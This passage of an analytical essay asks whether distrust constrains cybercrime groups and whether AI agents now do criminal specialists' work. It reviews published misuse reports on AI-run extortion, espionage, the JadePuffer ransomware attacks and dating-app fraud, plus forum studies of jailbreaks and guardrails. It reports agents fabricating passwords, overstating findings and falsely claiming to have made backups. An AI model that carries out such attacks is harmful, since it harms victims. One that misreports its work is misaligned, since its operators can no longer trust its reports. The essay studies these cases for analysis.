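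An organiser who moves from the open forums towards the core has fewer candidates to choose from but knows much more about each one. Partners who meet in person generally know each other's real names, and a cheat again has to worry about violence. Smaller groups also have less need for written rules, because members can learn what the others expect of them.

Offenders can operate in more than one layer. On Darkode, some senior sellers advertised in the entry-level market even though they had access to more exclusive sections, apparently because it had more customers. This is consistent with strangers being acceptable as customers but too risky as long-term partners.

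It is harder to say how much cybercrime is run by people who know each other offline. Lusthaus told the University of Oxford that he began his research expecting cybercrime to be almost purely virtual, but he kept finding offenders who had met online and then in person, and groups of acquaintances who had decided to start an online scam together. Europol's *Crime Areas* (2014) says that cybercriminals rarely know each other offline, but it was describing online markets, where most people are only buying or selling. Both observations could be correct if offenders trade with strangers and form groups with people they know.

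Distrust may not be the only reason offline groups are common in some places. Friends are easy to recruit, and coders in the same city may turn to crime together because the legal jobs are poor. Lusthaus himself emphasises that Russia, Ukraine and some of their neighbours train many excellent programmers but offer them few well-paid jobs. An organiser there could build a team from acquaintances without ever considering whether to trust strangers.

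### Betrayal inside ransomware groups

Conti and BlackCat, the two ransomware groups whose collapse is best documented, both grew large before they failed. Conti fell apart in 2022, when its boss apparently left with most of the wages. BlackCat closed in 2024 after apparently keeping an affiliate's share of a $22 million ransom.

In both cases, the people at the top apparently took the money. Better vetting of recruits would not have helped, since it was the recruits who lost out. An outsider leaked Conti's chats, more because of the war in Ukraine than out of greed.

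These cases suggest that distrust may limit how long a large group lasts more than how large it can become. But two famous collapses are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since a group whose members share out the money and retire quietly attracts much less attention.

Ransomware attacks continued after Conti and BlackCat shut down. *Ecosystem-based framework for organized cybercrime* (Oghazi, Kordestani and Mostaghel, 2026) cites the security company Symantec's counts of 2,859 attacks in 2022, 4,713 in 2023 and 4,873 in 2024. Attacks rose by 65% in the year after Conti fell apart, though the 2022 count may have been low partly because of Conti's collapse. They rose by only 3% in 2024, the year BlackCat closed. Some affiliates may have become warier after another affiliate lost a share of $22 million, but police were also putting more pressure on ransomware groups by then, and yearly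 totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

### The case that distrust is only a cost

The main objection to the claim that distrust limits cybercrime is that cybercrime has grown so much. By 2015 there were roughly 800 criminal forums, according to the prosecutor in the Darkode case. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and the meat company JBS paid $11 million. Lusthaus observed in 2018 that collaboration among cybercriminals was widespread, contrary to what one would expect. A theory that predicts criminals will stay in tiny groups has at least exaggerated the problem if they go on to build an industry.

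On this view, cybercriminals budget for distrust roughly as supermarkets budget for shoplifting. Lusthaus's interviewees said escrow usually cost 3–5%, a little below the range that Yip and colleagues found. Many legal businesses pay middlemen more than that. "Ivan", an Eastern European in the malware trade, hired a programmer he had found on a forum for about $8,000. The programmer asked for 30% in advance and Ivan sent all of it. Ivan said that if the man had disappeared, he would probably have done nothing and accepted the loss. "Lance", another former offender, had little sympathy for criminals who complained: "you're in the business of stealing money, you're going to get ripped off."

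Legal trade is not always much better. "Dave", a former spammer who now works in legitimate business, told Lusthaus that companies with signed contracts had cheated him more often than criminals had. Fraud is a serious problem on eBay. Ordinary courts see only some disputes and fully resolve even fewer, so Darkode's record of clear outcomes in 23% of cases looks less bad by comparison.

Lusthaus argues that criminals overcame distrust by building institutions, and that the growth of cybercrime depended on them. That growth therefore doesn't show that distrust was harmless. Offenders mostly worked alone until forums gave them records, arbitration and escrow, and many went back to small groups when DarkMarket showed that an administrator could be an FBI agent. If distrust had always been a minor problem, they would have had little reason to build such institutions or to retreat when these failed.

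I think this answer works against anyone who believes that distrust never mattered, but it concedes a good deal to the objection.

Criminals can rebuild the institutions they lose. Two new forums replaced ShadowCrew within about two years, and Darkode was already open, or about to open, when DarkMarket closed. Yip and colleagues note that people who meet on a forum can keep working together by email or chat after it closes. They lose time and contacts with each closure, but they recover. It is also unclear how much of the growth the institutions explain. Oghazi and colleagues, who reviewed 92 articles on organised cybercrime, observe that studies of how criminals build trust still focus on particular cases.

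### Ceiling, cost or selection

Distrust could limit cybercrime by setting a hard ceiling on it, by making it harder, or by selecting who can take part. The case of a capable organiser who wants to start a ransomware group but knows nobody in the business illustrates the difference.

If distrust is a hard ceiling, any group above a certain size falls apart, however well connected its organiser is. If it is a cost, the organiser can hire strangers, pay for escrow, lose some money to cheats and still make a profit. If it works by selection, success depends on whom the organiser knows, so someone with three talented and loyal friends can start a group that an equally able person without them cannot. The number of groups then depends on how often people with the right skills happen to know each other.

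The evidence most strongly contradicts the claim that distrust sets a hard limit on the size of cybercrime groups. Conti employed dozens of people, and other groups have had offices and salaried staff. Distrust may still prevent large groups from lasting, but the evidence for this depends heavily on a few well-known collapses.

Distrust makes trading in cybercrime markets more expensive. People who buy malware or stolen data from strangers pay fees, keep most deals small and write off their losses, but few of them seem to give up because of distrust.

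Selection fits the evidence on partnerships better. Scott asked his existing contacts before he tried a forum. After DarkMarket, experienced offenders withdrew to working with people they could vet themselves, and the Romanian fraudsters described earlier worked with people from the same school or neighbourhood. Organisers also have the most reason to choose people they know for jobs where a partner could do the most damage, such as coding and laundering.

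The best-supported conclusion is therefore that distrust makes it harder for criminals to buy things and influences whom they choose as partners. The evidence for its influence on partner choice is weaker than it looks, because friends have other reasons to work together and nobody has counted the groups that never formed. Researchers could learn more by studying forum posts in which people looked for long-term partners, checking how many found one and whether the partners already knew each other.

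The second step of the argument about AI agents is that the difficulty of finding trustworthy specialists limits how many groups form and how large they grow. This is true only with qualifications. Distrust has not stopped the cybercrime industry from growing or some groups from becoming large, but it has probably kept out able people who lack connections. Those people would gain the most from an agent that could do a partner's work. Established groups have already found people they can work with, so an agent would mainly save them wages, fees and losses to cheats.

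## Cases in which AI agents did the work of specialists

Since August 2025, AI companies and security firms have reported cases in which agents carried out large parts of real crimes. These cases are the most direct evidence for the third step of the argument, that agents can do the specialists' work. Most show that an agent did much of the work, but it is often unclear whether the agent replaced anyone.

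### A test for substitution

An agent has substituted for a specialist only if the operator would otherwise have needed another person, and the agent did that person's job well enough for the operation to succeed. A hacker whose agent writes a program the hacker could have written over a weekend saves time, but would not have needed to hire anyone. An organiser who cannot code still needs a coder if the agent's ransomware crashes on the victim's machines.

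Criminals need other people for their time as well as their skill. A hacker who can break into one company a week by hand needs three equally skilled colleagues to break into four. If an AI agent lets the hacker break into four alone, it has replaced those colleagues, even though the hacker is no more skilled than before.

Investigators can often see what an agent did, but they rarely know what the operator could have done without it or who else could have helped. Several reports give the agent's share of the work, with figures such as 80–90% or 95%, but these don't directly show how many people it replaced. Suppose a group has four specialists and an agent takes over 90% of each one's job. The group can shrink to one person if that person can do all the remaining work, but if the rest of each job requires a different specialist, it still needs all four for fewer hours.

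### Seventeen victims in a month

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The agent looked for ways into networks, worked inside them and wrote some of the programs it needed. It then sorted the stolen data, used victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. It also drew up what the report calls "profit plans", which compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or threatening individual donors. A conventional group might have used an access broker, an affiliate, a coder and an analyst like Zolotarjovs, who went through stolen files for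 Karakurt.

The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic also mentions demands above $500,000. It gives no figure for money received. The agent prepared for a negotiation, but there is no public evidence of whether it tried to bargain or how well it would have done.

Anthropic concludes that one operator with AI can have the impact of an entire criminal team. The operator in this case seems to have been short of time rather than completely unskilled. The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some knowledge of hacking, and Anthropic describes such attacks as "more difficult and time-consuming" for an individual to carry out by hand. Still, few people could handle 17 victims in a month alone, so the agent probably replaced extra attackers at that scale.

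The criminal relied on stolen data for extortion and never encrypted anything, so the AI agent did not replace a ransomware developer. This kind of extortion does not require one, with or without an agent.

Two other cases in the same report help distinguish a lack of skill from a problem of coordination. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without it. The AI reduced the skill each worker needed, but it did not obviously replace a partner. In the second case, people with few technical skills used AI to develop ransomware. This is closer to replacing a coder, although anyone who sells the ransomware still has to find customers and convince them that it works.

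### A state group with plenty of staff

Three months later, Anthropic published a case with much less human involvement. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

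Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving it permission to continue. Anthropic contrasts this with the earlier extortion case, in which the criminal started with already compromised access and directed the work much more closely.

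The agent also made things up and "frequently overstated findings". It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anyone can try a password, but recognising that an apparently secret document is already public may take some expertise. This group had experts available.

The case is weak evidence about criminal recruitment, because a state can hire openly, check people's backgrounds and prosecute those who leak. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and found signs that it passed its access on to other teams. The group seems to have used agents to get more out of an organisation it already had. It also had no ransom to negotiate and no money to launder, so the case gives no evidence about whether agents could do those parts of a criminal operation.

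The espionage case shows that an agent could do much of a skilled attacker's job against serious targets in 2025, but it leaves open whether anyone without a skilled attacker could have got the same result.

### Criminals in the September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more useful on that point because it covers several operations by criminals and one by a lone activist. It describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

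The largest criminal case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the same operation collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations, and "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". In another break-in, an affiliate started with one stolen credential and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

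There is better evidence here that the agents supplied something the operators lacked. Anthropic writes that the operators often gave the AI a general goal and may not have understood the systems they were attacking. Without the AI, they would have had to learn about each system or find somebody who already knew it. One French-speaking affiliate also used Claude to help develop their shop for stolen payment-card records, so the agent did some of a web developer's work as well. Even with a capable agent, the same person carelessly exposed details of their own servers and accounts.

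The affiliates still belonged to a collective. They used their own tools and methods, but the company assesses them as part of the same operation. The company does not explain what they gained from membership. One plausible benefit is the group's name, since victims are more likely to take a threat seriously from a group with a record of carrying threats out. A newcomer who uses an agent to write a threatening letter still lacks that record.

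In another case, a Russian-speaking actor who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim. The actor asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums, but Anthropic reports no payment. The actor then used agents to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The agents saved an impressive amount of labour, but the actor already had much of the necessary skill from earlier attacks. The actor's main goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and more than a dozen routes to it failed.

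The clearest example of one person doing a team's technical work comes from outside profit-driven crime. A French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. The activist also built a database of tens of millions of records for looking up people connected with a political movement. Anthropic says one person created the whole platform. A comparable project would normally take several programmers and attackers. However, because the activist's aim was to expose people rather than make money, the work never required a negotiator or a launderer.

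### The dating apps that still hired people

The same report describes a fraud in which a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and the studio charged users to continue the conversations. The studio recruited humans for the jobs it didn't give to AI, which is unusually direct evidence of which jobs it thought AI could do.

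Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. A worker sending one message every 30 seconds for eight hours would send 960 a day, so the studio would have needed about 175 workers every day to match Claude's output. This figure is only illustrative, and without AI the studio might have run a smaller fraud. But at the scale the studio chose, Claude did the work of a large staff.

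The studio also put real people on the app, about one for every three AI personas. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince victims that the service was authentic. They earned money for each message, call and follow, and another AI model suggested replies for them to send.

AI replaced many fairly unskilled jobs here. Without it, the studio would have struggled to manage and pay a large group of workers, not to find one brilliant coder it could trust. Replacing workers with AI can therefore ease a coordination bottleneck even when enough people could do the work.

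Across its cyber cases, Anthropic found that humans stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. It also found that more autonomy did not always mean more damage, since several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

### JadePuffer and the missing key

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported an attack by an operator called JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, called it the first documented case of agentic ransomware, "driven end-to-end" by a language model. The agent entered one internet-facing machine, moved to a company's database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

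There is good evidence that a model was doing the technical work. The attack's programs contained plain-language comments explaining the purpose of each step, which human attackers rarely write in code they will use once. The agent issued more than 600 distinct sets of instructions. When a login failed, it found the cause and sent a correction 31 seconds later. It also responded sensibly to text it found on the first machine, which a fixed program would have ignored.

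The attack was less autonomous than many readers took "end-to-end" to mean. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* quotes coverage that described it as run "without any human oversight". But in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark explained that a person had set up the operation, chosen the victim and provided the servers. The agent also used an administrator's password that it had not found in the victim's systems. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in, while Clark's own report leaves its origin open.

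The agent replaced an affiliate for most of the attack, assuming the operator could not have done that work personally. It did not replace the host, and someone or something else may have done the access broker's job.

The agent did much worse as a ransomware developer. It generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so nobody could have restored the victim's records, even after payment. The agent also claimed in its comments that it had backed up the databases it was deleting, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

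The payment address is the standard example of its type in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin, and the operator could conceivably control it. Clark could not tell which explanation was right.

If the operator did control the address, the attack could have made money from a victim who paid without asking for proof, and that victim would have lost both the money and the data. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that the attack could never have paid out. But a ransomware group that cannot restore files will struggle to persuade later victims to pay. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, suggests that the aim may have been to destroy data. In that case the missing key was not a failure,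 but the attack is weak evidence about whether agents can run an extortion business.

The first machine may also have been easy to enter. Clark refers to "planted" text on it, and JadePuffer was able to return to it in July. Both details suggest that Sysdig had deliberately left the machine open as a decoy to attract attackers, though Clark does not say so. If so, breaking into it was a poor test of JadePuffer's skill.

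*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a second campaign later that month that used the same contact address and a purpose-built encryption program. The operator fixed an earlier mistake by protecting the key in a way that should let them recover it. The new ransom note had no Bitcoin address and told victims to email for payment instructions, so a person, or perhaps another agent, would have to reply.

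It is not known who wrote the new program, but the answer matters for the substitution test. If an agent wrote it, agents went from failing at the developer's job to doing it competently within weeks. If the operator wrote or bought it, the first attack had shown that the job still needed a human. Clark describes the program as an investment the operator made between campaigns, which is consistent with both possibilities.

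ZeroFox, another security company, goes much further. It argues that a shortage of in-house experts or capable affiliates has "very likely been the primary throttle on ransomware supply for years", and that JadePuffer shows an agent can now make up for that shortage. The case supports the claim that an agent can carry out the technical attack. But it gives no evidence that a ransom was paid, and a single case involving an operator of unknown ability cannot show what had limited other attackers.

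### Agents inside ordinary ransomware attacks

Other cases from 2026 involve attackers who look more like conventional ransomware criminals. Northwave's *How AI Is Changing the Ransomware Kill Chain* (2026) describes an attack on a victim's own network and several of its cloud systems. Unusually, the security company's investigators found a machine that the attacker had used, with reports on it, apparently written by Claude, listing the steps the agent had carried out.

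Northwave says the agent carried out 95% of the attack but doesn't explain how it measured this. The agent found several ways in and used more than one, and it wrote many of its programs specifically for this victim. Investigators counted more than 50 scripts, all created within a few hours. They wondered why a criminal interested in money would do so much more after reaching the objective. The simplest explanation is that extra work requires very little from an agent's operator.

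The agent's reports did not cover the last stage, when somebody released the ransomware. Northwave suggests that either the model refused or the operator preferred to do it by hand. The difference matters for the substitution test because an operator who preferred to do it by hand did not need another person, while one whose agent refused needed to have the skill or know someone who did.

Humans and agents shared the work more evenly in the attack on British schools described in *3AM Hits European Schools*. An affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM broke into one school's systems in September 2026 and then created connections to other schools in the same organisation. Baciu, a researcher at the security company Bitdefender, published the analysis that November.

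Baciu's main evidence is timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came between 40 and 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally take longer over a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took several minutes. Baciu infers that a person was choosing each new task and a model was handling the retries. Some commands also contained mistakes that look like the result of a model writing from memory without checking the manual.

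Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it inferred all of this from behaviour. Baciu allows that a person may have been copying instructions and results back and forth by hand, in which case the model helped but hardly acted as an agent.

Quick retries can make an unreliable agent effective. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and an agent succeeds at each with probability 0.95. If one failure ends the attack, the agent completes all 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it notices every failure and gets one more independent attempt at each failed step, its chance of success at each step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing rises to about 95%. But agents don't always notice their failures. The espionage group's agent sometimes reported successes that had not happened, and an agent has no reason to retry a step it counts as a success. JadePuffer's agent could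 detect a failed login, but nothing alerted it that it had discarded the key.

The affiliate in the schools case still used 3AM's ransomware and had to rely on the group, as BlackCat's affiliates did. If an agent replaced anyone, it was a second attacker who would have helped with slow, repetitive technical work, and the affiliate may never have planned to work with one.

### Which cases become public

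All of these cases come from organisations that chose to publish them. Anthropic says that its September examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* quotes this warning, but its headline alone gives a rather different impression.

Published cases cannot show how often an agent succeeds at a specialist's job. Suppose 1,000 people try to run an extortion scheme with an agent, 990 give up after a few hours, and the AI company writes about the most impressive of the other ten. The report would be accurate, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about the odds of success. Security firms also miss most failures, because criminals whose agents achieve nothing leave no victim to call an incident responder.

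Selection can also hide successes, because an AI company can report only the misuse it detects on its own models, and the most careful operators are the least likely to be detected. The hacking and fraud cases in the September report may also understate what the best agents could do without safeguards, because none of them involved Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos.

Security companies have a commercial reason to emphasise new threats, since they sell protection against them. Being first also helps, and both Sysdig and Bitdefender presented their cases as firsts of some kind. A calmer response can attract customers too. Within a week of Sysdig's announcement, its competitor Expel published *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026). AI companies have mixed incentives, because a report of misuse advertises both how capable their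 models are and how well they police them.

Details that weaken the publisher's own story are the most credible. Sysdig had little to gain from reporting that the agentic ransomware it described lost the key, and Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that its model made up results for spies. Precise-sounding percentages such as 95% deserve less weight, especially when the publisher doesn't explain whether they count commands, hours or stages of the attack.

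Controlled tests avoid part of the selection problem. Researchers can run a model on the same practice network many times, count its failures as well as its successes, and ensure that no human helps. But a practice network has no victims to extort. The tests can show whether an agent is able to do the attacker's job, but not whether a particular criminal would otherwise have needed a partner.

### What the agents replaced

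The third step of the argument holds best for breaking into networks and working inside them. Agents did most of that work in several unrelated cases, for criminals as well as for a state, and investigators at different companies concluded this from different kinds of evidence. Agents also wrote a lot of usable software, though JadePuffer's first attempt at ransomware would not have let a victim who paid recover their data.

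The evidence that operators would otherwise have needed partners is weaker. It is strongest for the lone activist, the dating-app studio and the ShinyHunters affiliates who did not understand the systems they attacked. Several other operators already had experience, staff or the backing of a ransomware group. None of the hacking cases documents a beginner with no connections who used agents to run an extortion scheme through to a paid ransom, which would best support the argument.

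The table shows who or what did each job. "Unknown" means that the published account does not settle it.

| Case | Choosing victims | Carrying out the attack | Writing software | Dealing with victims | Collecting money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Human and agent | Agent, with human direction | Mostly agent | Agent wrote demands; any talks unknown | Unknown |
| State espionage | Human | Mostly agent, with human approval | Human and agent | Not needed | Not needed |
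| ShinyHunters affiliates | Mostly human | Mostly agent | Human and agent | Unknown | Mostly human |
| Hotel-booking attacker | Human | Mostly agent | Human and agent | Unknown | No payment reported |
| Lone activist | Human | Human and agents | Human and agent | Not needed | Not needed |
| Dating apps | Not needed; users joined | Not needed | Human and agent | Mostly AI, plus hired people | Outside payment companies |
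| JadePuffer, first attack | Human | Agent, using a password of unknown origin | Agent, but it lost the key | Agent wrote the note | Doubtful payment address |
| Northwave's ransomware case | Unknown | Mostly agent; final stage unknown | Agent wrote attack scripts | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3AM and the schools | Unknown | Human and probably agent | Ransomware came from 3AM | Unknown | Unknown |

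## What has changed in the wider cybercrime market

A few operators with capable agents can do a lot of damage without changing how most cybercriminals work. The market as a whole changes only if many people use agents and groups hire differently as a result. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for signs of this in several years of conversations on criminal forums. They began by imagining two futures, one with the largest change they thought likely and one with the smallest.

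### A gang in a box, or the same business with faster coding

The largest change is the Stand-Alone Complex, a scenario whose name comes from the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. Developers package the work of a whole criminal gang into software, which one person runs for passive income. The operator would still need some human help, because improvised tools break, police and technology companies respond, and rivals compete for the same servers and customers. But most of the remaining jobs would be low-skilled maintenance. A ransomware organiser might stop looking for a coder or an affiliate and instead pay somebody to keep the software running.

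Vibercrime is the smallest change, in which criminals adopt AI piecemeal and keep their business models. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means asking a model for software in plain language and paying little attention to the code it writes. Skilled coders get somewhat more done, though they spend part of the time they save checking the results. One coder may be able to maintain software for several groups. Less skilled people also enter the business, and many sell fragile products they don't understand.

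Vibercrime could reduce the number of coders the market needs without making it any easier to form a group. Suppose three groups each employ a coder, and AI then lets one coder serve all three. Each group still has to find a coder and trust that person with its source code, and a disloyal coder could betray all three groups.

Hughes and colleagues are not entirely consistent about group size. They write that the Vibercrime scenario would leave the organisation of cybercrime largely the same, but also that it would drastically cut the staff needed to start and expand a criminal business. Smaller groups would therefore fit either scenario. A better sign of the Stand-Alone Complex would be criminals switching from buying access, malware and laundering separately to buying a complete operation.

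### How the forum study worked

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched them for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Some search words, such as "model" and "prompt", were broad, so many of these threads had little to do with using AI for crime.

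The researchers read 3,203 threads closely. Of these, 600 came from random samples, half of them spread across topics. A language model selected the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. About a fifth of its selections were irrelevant. The relevant ones would have been misleading on their own, because they covered only the kind of discussion the researchers had asked for and left out much more common uses of AI.

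The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. If the search covered the same forums, this means about 11,000 new threads a month, compared with 2,600 before. But they read only 575 threads for the extension, and a language model had selected all but 27 of them. The findings for 2026 are therefore less reliable than those for earlier years.

### Novices, skilled users and guardrails

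Novices got little from AI. Many asked for free access to "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no guardrails and often as trained for crime. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used these products successfully to learn or to build working tools. People claiming to be the developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and anybody could get similar results elsewhere. Interest in such products has declined since early 2024.

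A beginner who uses a chatbot to write code has to know what to ask for and notice when the code is wrong. Forums were already full of ready-made scripts, some of them free, and these were usually more useful to a novice than code from a chatbot. Crime-as-a-service had already reduced the skill needed for much of this work, which left less for AI to do.

Skilled users benefited mostly by using chatbots where they had previously searched for error messages or checked a cheat sheet. Many of the positive accounts were about legitimate jobs or hobbies. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers saw no credible account on these forums of a language model finding a new security flaw.

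Guardrails seem to be part of the explanation. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks, or ways of getting around a model's guardrails, had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models, but found them slower and much less capable. Others paid for sexual images of real people that mainstream models would not produce. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of such services, because a rising price would indicate that guardrails were making the images harder to produce.

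Guardrails can discourage people from building large criminal operations on top of a model, even if a determined individual can get past them. A jailbreak that works once is enough to commit one fraud, but someone who sells a criminal service by the month needs it to keep working, or customers will demand their money back. An obstacle that lasts only a week can therefore still matter to such a business.

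The evidence that guardrails hold back criminals comes largely from complaints, and people who find a reliable jailbreak have good reason not to mention it. Guardrails also do little to restrict general programming, because a request for a website or a database looks the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster. The ShinyHunters affiliates and other operators in Anthropic's reports used guarded models for a lot of harmful work. Guardrails probably hold back casual users much more than committed ones.

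### Automation of routine work

Hughes and colleagues argue that coding was never the main limit on most cybercrime. Much of the work is administration, such as looking after servers, dealing with customers and moving money. Agents that did these jobs could reduce the need for staff even if they wrote no malware.

Yet up to the end of 2025 there was almost no discussion of using agents for such work. The researchers also found no market in AI services for running servers, managing networks of hacked machines or cashing out. They had expected at least some guides, because forum members normally share and sell methods that work.

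AI had more effect on schemes that were already heavily automated and earned very little per attempt. People used it to mass-produce blogs for advertising money, run social media bots and talk to the victims of romance scams, though they still did a lot of editing and supervision by hand. Many also had to produce more just to earn the same amount. From 2024, blog operators complained that they were losing visitors to chatbots and Google's AI summaries, and they responded by publishing more pages.

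Some people selling sexual content found that customers had grown suspicious of automated replies and would pay more for a real person. The dating-app studio in Anthropic's report hired people for video calls, so it seems to have reached a similar conclusion.

### Claude and the shrinking market for freelance work

In January 2026, forum members began using Claude widely for vibe coding, at about the same time as legitimate software companies. According to Hughes and colleagues, members used it overwhelmingly for the general programming that an illegal business needs, and much less for code specific to crime. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. Discussion of agents increased, but it was mostly about bots and dull administrative jobs.

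Few people seemed to be getting rich. In 2026, members often posted that they had finished an AI-assisted project, then complained that they could not make money from it. In a typical discussion of personal finances, members described taking low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. This supports the view that their businesses had lacked customers or good ideas more than code.

Freelance programming work, which many forum members did for a living, was also becoming scarce. In late 2025 one web developer complained that the market was full of people who had vibe-coded a few projects and now advertised themselves as experienced professionals. By mid-2026 many members reported falling prices for software work. Some people who wrote malware for money were also worried. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes research by the security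 company Sophos in which forum users feared that AI tools would take paid work from people who write malicious code by hand.

AI could also affect criminal hiring through the legal job market. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs and a weak job market may push skilled developers towards fraud and cybercrime, and that this may turn out to be AI's most important effect on the cybercrime business. The University of Edinburgh, where Collier works, reports that many forum members have day jobs in IT and were panicking about losing them. Lusthaus made a similar argument about Russia and Ukraine, where many excellent programmers had few well-paid legal options.

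More unemployed coders would make it easier to find somebody with the right skills, but not necessarily somebody trustworthy. If inexperienced vibe coders enter the market in large numbers and the share of suitable candidates falls from one in ten, as in the earlier example, to one in twenty, an affiliate has to vet twice as many candidates. But people already in the business may know some of the newcomers as former colleagues or classmates, and could hire them without relying on a forum.

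So far, the evidence that developers have lost their work and then turned to crime consists of anxiety and complaints, and nobody has counted how many have done so. Falling prices for criminal coders would not settle the question, because prices would fall both if agents replaced those coders and if more coders were looking for work.

### What open forums miss

Anyone could join the forums in the study, but Lusthaus found that experienced offenders often prefer private groups. A gang with an agent that works well has little reason to tell strangers about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods usually spread, and that if private groups had made a breakthrough, a secondary market in tools or advice would have appeared on open forums. That is a reasonable expectation for something people can sell, but it is less convincing for an advantage that disappears once competitors have it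 too.

Their method could also miss something new. A computer program sorted the threads into topics and left out any that did not resemble at least a few others. When the researchers tested it on forum sections devoted to AI, it failed to place 43.7% of the threads. Those threads could easily include a practice that only a handful of people had discussed, though close reading might still have found it.

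*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) partly fills the gap. It uses a security company's data to study 163 conversations among 1,661 people between January and July 2025, on 21 forums that included elite ones open only by invitation or after strict vetting. Participants were curious about AI, but doubted how well it worked and worried about what it would do to their business models and their own security. Hughes and colleagues found similar attitudes on open forums, which makes it less likely that a revolution was under way outside the open forums, at least in early 2025. But the conversations ended just before Anthropic published its first major extortion case, and even elite forums are more public than private chats.

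A small new trade in AI help seemed to be emerging. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that elite forums had opened AI sections and that some posts offered help with setting up models, paid by the hour. A criminal who buys such help adds a specialist to the operation, though perhaps only briefly.

Fraudsters show a similar pattern. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026, and sorted them into six stages of fraud, from technical tools to laundering. Members often discussed generative AI in the communities for sharing knowledge, but rarely in those for carrying out frauds and extracting the money.

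Of the 50,761 users in the study, 71.6% posted in only one stage, while the 8.8% active in at least three wrote nearly half of all posts. This looks like a market of specialists connected by a few generalists. However, someone who posts once can appear in only one stage, and one person may use several nicknames, so the figures probably exaggerate how specialised people are. Researchers can still use them as a baseline to see whether active users start to post in more stages, as they might if agents let fraudsters do more of the work themselves.

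Several security companies see a faster-moving market. The ransomware specialist Halcyon describes a surge in AI crime tools for sale on the dark web (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*). In October 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the security company Bitsight's findings about an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums and a 67% jump in talk about AI agents. The tool may be an early example of the secondary market that Hughes and colleagues did not find in their data, which ended three months earlier.

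Advertisements are weak evidence of use, though, because sellers have as much reason to advertise bad products as good ones. The Dark AI products were widely publicised but had few satisfied customers. Palmer notes that the loudest enthusiasts and sceptics led the discussions that Sophos studied, while other criminals may be testing AI without posting about it.

### Whether ransomware groups have a reason to change

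Even if agents work well, established criminals may not bother with them. Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue in *Beyond the Hype*, published in August 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, that cybercriminals innovate when they have to. So many organisations are poorly protected that potential victims are practically unlimited. A group that makes money with ordinary phishing emails has little reason to spend time and take risks on something new.

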